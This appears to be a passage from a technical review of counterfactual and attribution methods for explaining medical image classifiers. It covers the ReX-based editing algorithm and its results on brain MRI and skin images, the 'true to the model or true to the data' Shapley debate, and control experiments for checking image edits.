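Researchers who only want to explain the classifier don't need the patient's true counterfactual. They still depend on a generator, though, and Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that this explains "one black-box model using another". Their objection has roughly these steps:

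1. The explanation depends on the classifier's response to an edited image.
2. A generator determined what that image contains.
3. The generator's training and design influenced its choices in ways that people can't easily inspect.
4. Another generator could have produced a different image, and the classifier could have responded differently.
5. The explanation therefore reflects both networks, and a reader can't separate their contributions.

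The premises are sound, but the last part of the conclusion is too strong. An auditor needs to know what an inpainter drew, such as a blood vessel, and whether it affected the score. The auditor can test both without knowing why the inpainter drew it. Researchers could also measure how much the choice of generator matters by using several different inpainters.

The objection is more serious when a search produces the edited scan, because that scan is itself the explanation and may lack a feature, such as large bleeds in the retina, only because the generator can't draw it. When an auditor removes a chosen nodule, the generator can still distort the nodule's score, but the auditor has already chosen which structure to test.

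Methods that don't use a generator also rely on assumptions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of 105 works that no attribution method is free of them. A grey square is easier to understand than a diffusion model, but assuming that the square can represent healthy lung is much worse than assuming that the model's output can.

### Editing without a generator

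Kelly and colleagues propose an alternative that takes its material from the classifier's own explanations. They first run a tool called ReX on images that the classifier labels as diseased. ReX covers different parts of an image with a fixed value, usually zero, and runs the classifier each time. It uses the results to find a small set of pixels that preserves the label when everything else is covered. For a "complete" explanation, covering only those pixels must also change the label.

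The algorithm then edits an image that the classifier labels as healthy:

1. Find the most similar image with a "diseased" label, and list the pixel values in its explanation.
2. Place a small rectangle on the healthy-labelled image, centred where the explanation lies in the other image. A clinician can also choose the place.
3. Move each pixel in the rectangle one step towards the closest value on the list, and run the classifier. Take further steps until the label changes or the image is too far from the original.
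4. If the label hasn't changed, try a larger rectangle. If it has, smooth the outline of the edit.

The procedure is deterministic and trains no new network. Kelly and colleagues tested it on 560 brain MRI images and 277 skin images that existing classifiers had labelled negative, correctly or incorrectly. They counted an edit as successful if it changed the label and stayed within a set distance of the original. The table shows their results with complete explanations. LPIPS measures the difference between the features that a neural network extracts from two images. Both distances are 0 for identical images.

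| Images | Successful edits | LPIPS limit | Limit on 1 − SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 85% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Skin | 67% | 0.48 | 0.21 |

At these limits, it did better than GANterfactual and the diffusion method MoPaDi. GANterfactual changed the label of most brain images, but its edits were large and looked much alike. On the skin images, both generative methods had higher success rates under looser limits, as did pasting in the other image's explanation.

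The comparison favours the new algorithm because it stops as soon as the label changes, whereas GANterfactual is designed to reach complete certainty. The new algorithm also still has the problem of fillers, because ReX finds its explanations by covering most of an image with zeros.

If editing a scan changes the classifier's label, this shows only that the new pixel values are enough to change the output. A bright rectangle without a tumour's shape or texture might have the same effect as a tumour.

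A common reply in favour of realistic edits is that an unrealistic image tests the classifier on inputs it will never receive in practice. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* criticises explanation methods that splice data points together and run the model on the result. If no patient's scan will ever contain the rectangle, the classifier's response to it may be irrelevant to patients.

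Kelly and colleagues answer that an audit is about the classifier's decisions, so the edited image doesn't have to be clinically plausible. They want to expose cases where a small change that looks nothing like disease turns "healthy" into "diseased". This is a good reason to include unrealistic edits in a test of robustness, since real scans contain metal snaps and scanner faults, and someone could tamper with a scan. But such edits are poor explanations of a particular patient's score, because they may trigger a failure that had no part in the original prediction.

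### True to the data or true to the model

Researchers who explain models of tabular data have a related dispute about what should replace a removed feature. Let $x_S$ be the features that stay and $X_R$ the ones to replace. The two options are

$$v_{\text{model}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_R)\big], \qquad v_{\text{data}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_R) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

These are the same options as marginal sampling of image patches, which ignores the features left in the image, and conditional sampling, which depends on them.

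Suppose half of all patients have both a nodule and an enlarged lymph node, and the other half have neither. A classifier outputs 1 if there is a nodule and 0 otherwise, so its average output is 0.5. For a patient with both, independent replacement gives the nodule a Shapley value of 0.5 and the lymph node 0. Conditional replacement gives each 0.25, even though the classifier never uses the lymph node, because every patient with an enlarged lymph node also has a nodule.

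Janzing and colleagues, whose paper contains an abstract version of this example, conclude that independent replacement is the right choice. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict deaths from four features, none of which was body mass index. Conditional replacement still gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with those features.

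They then compared independent and conditional replacement on two tasks. In the first, they tried to lower loan applicants' predicted risk of default by setting the highest-ranked features to their average values. Independent replacement worked much better because it ranked the features the model used. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional replacement found more of the 40, because a model that uses only one gene from a correlated group may use the wrong one.

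An audit is closer to the loan example, so it should be true to the model. In practice, though, independent replacement may insert content that does not fit its surroundings. Conditional replacement avoids this, but *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that it requires probabilities that are hard to estimate.

The Sybil audit stays true to the model by removing or keeping each nodule regardless of the others. It also keeps the scan realistic, because the inpainter fills each hole with tissue that is likely given the surroundings.

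This compromise works best when structures are largely independent of their surroundings. Chen and colleagues point out that the two options agree when features are independent, and they suggest describing inputs in terms of independent factors. Whole nodules are closer to independent than single voxels are, but a tumour and its swelling are strongly linked. Conditional replacement wouldn't recover the patient's true counterfactual there either, because it reproduces every correlation with the tumour, including those the tumour didn't cause.

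### Separating the structure from the generator

Researchers can check for the different sources of editing error with a set of controls:

| Control | What the researcher does | Expected result if the edit is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Null edit | Cuts out a nodule, pastes it back in the same place and blends it in | The score stays the same |
| Sham edit | Inpaints healthy tissue near the structure, using a mask of the same size and shape | The score hardly changes |
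| Check for remnants | Runs a separate nodule detector on the edited scan | The detector finds nothing at the site |
| Other generators | Repeats the removal with inpainters of different designs | The shifts are similar |
| Separate removal | Removes the tumour, the swelling and then both | The scores show what each contributes |
| Known answer | Repeats the edits on classifiers trained to use or to ignore the structure | The shift is large for the first and near zero for the second |

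Vishnubhatla and colleagues treat the null edit as a basic requirement, because setting a variable to the value it already has should change nothing. They prove that their editor passes exactly. An inpainter with an empty mask also passes automatically, so its pass is not evidence of its quality. The test in the table is harder because the blending step redraws the nodule.

Sham edits give the most direct estimate of the editing error. The Sybil audit used them on random lung regions and the mammogram test used them on healthy tissue, but neither matched the size and position of each lesion. If 95% of matched sham edits changed the log-odds by less than 0.2, a shift of 1.35 from editing a nodule would be very unlikely to come from ordinary inpainting artifacts, though a shift of 0.15 easily could.

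The check for remnants is meant to find leftover rims, which sham edits can't reveal. A detector is more useful here than a reader study because it can check every scan. But it can still miss a faint remnant that affects the classifier, so the removal is worth repeating with a slightly wider mask.

Researchers could test the effect of some objects without using the generator. For example, they could scan a phantom, a physical model of the chest, with and without ECG electrodes and compare Sybil's outputs. However, Sybil may respond differently to a phantom than to a patient.
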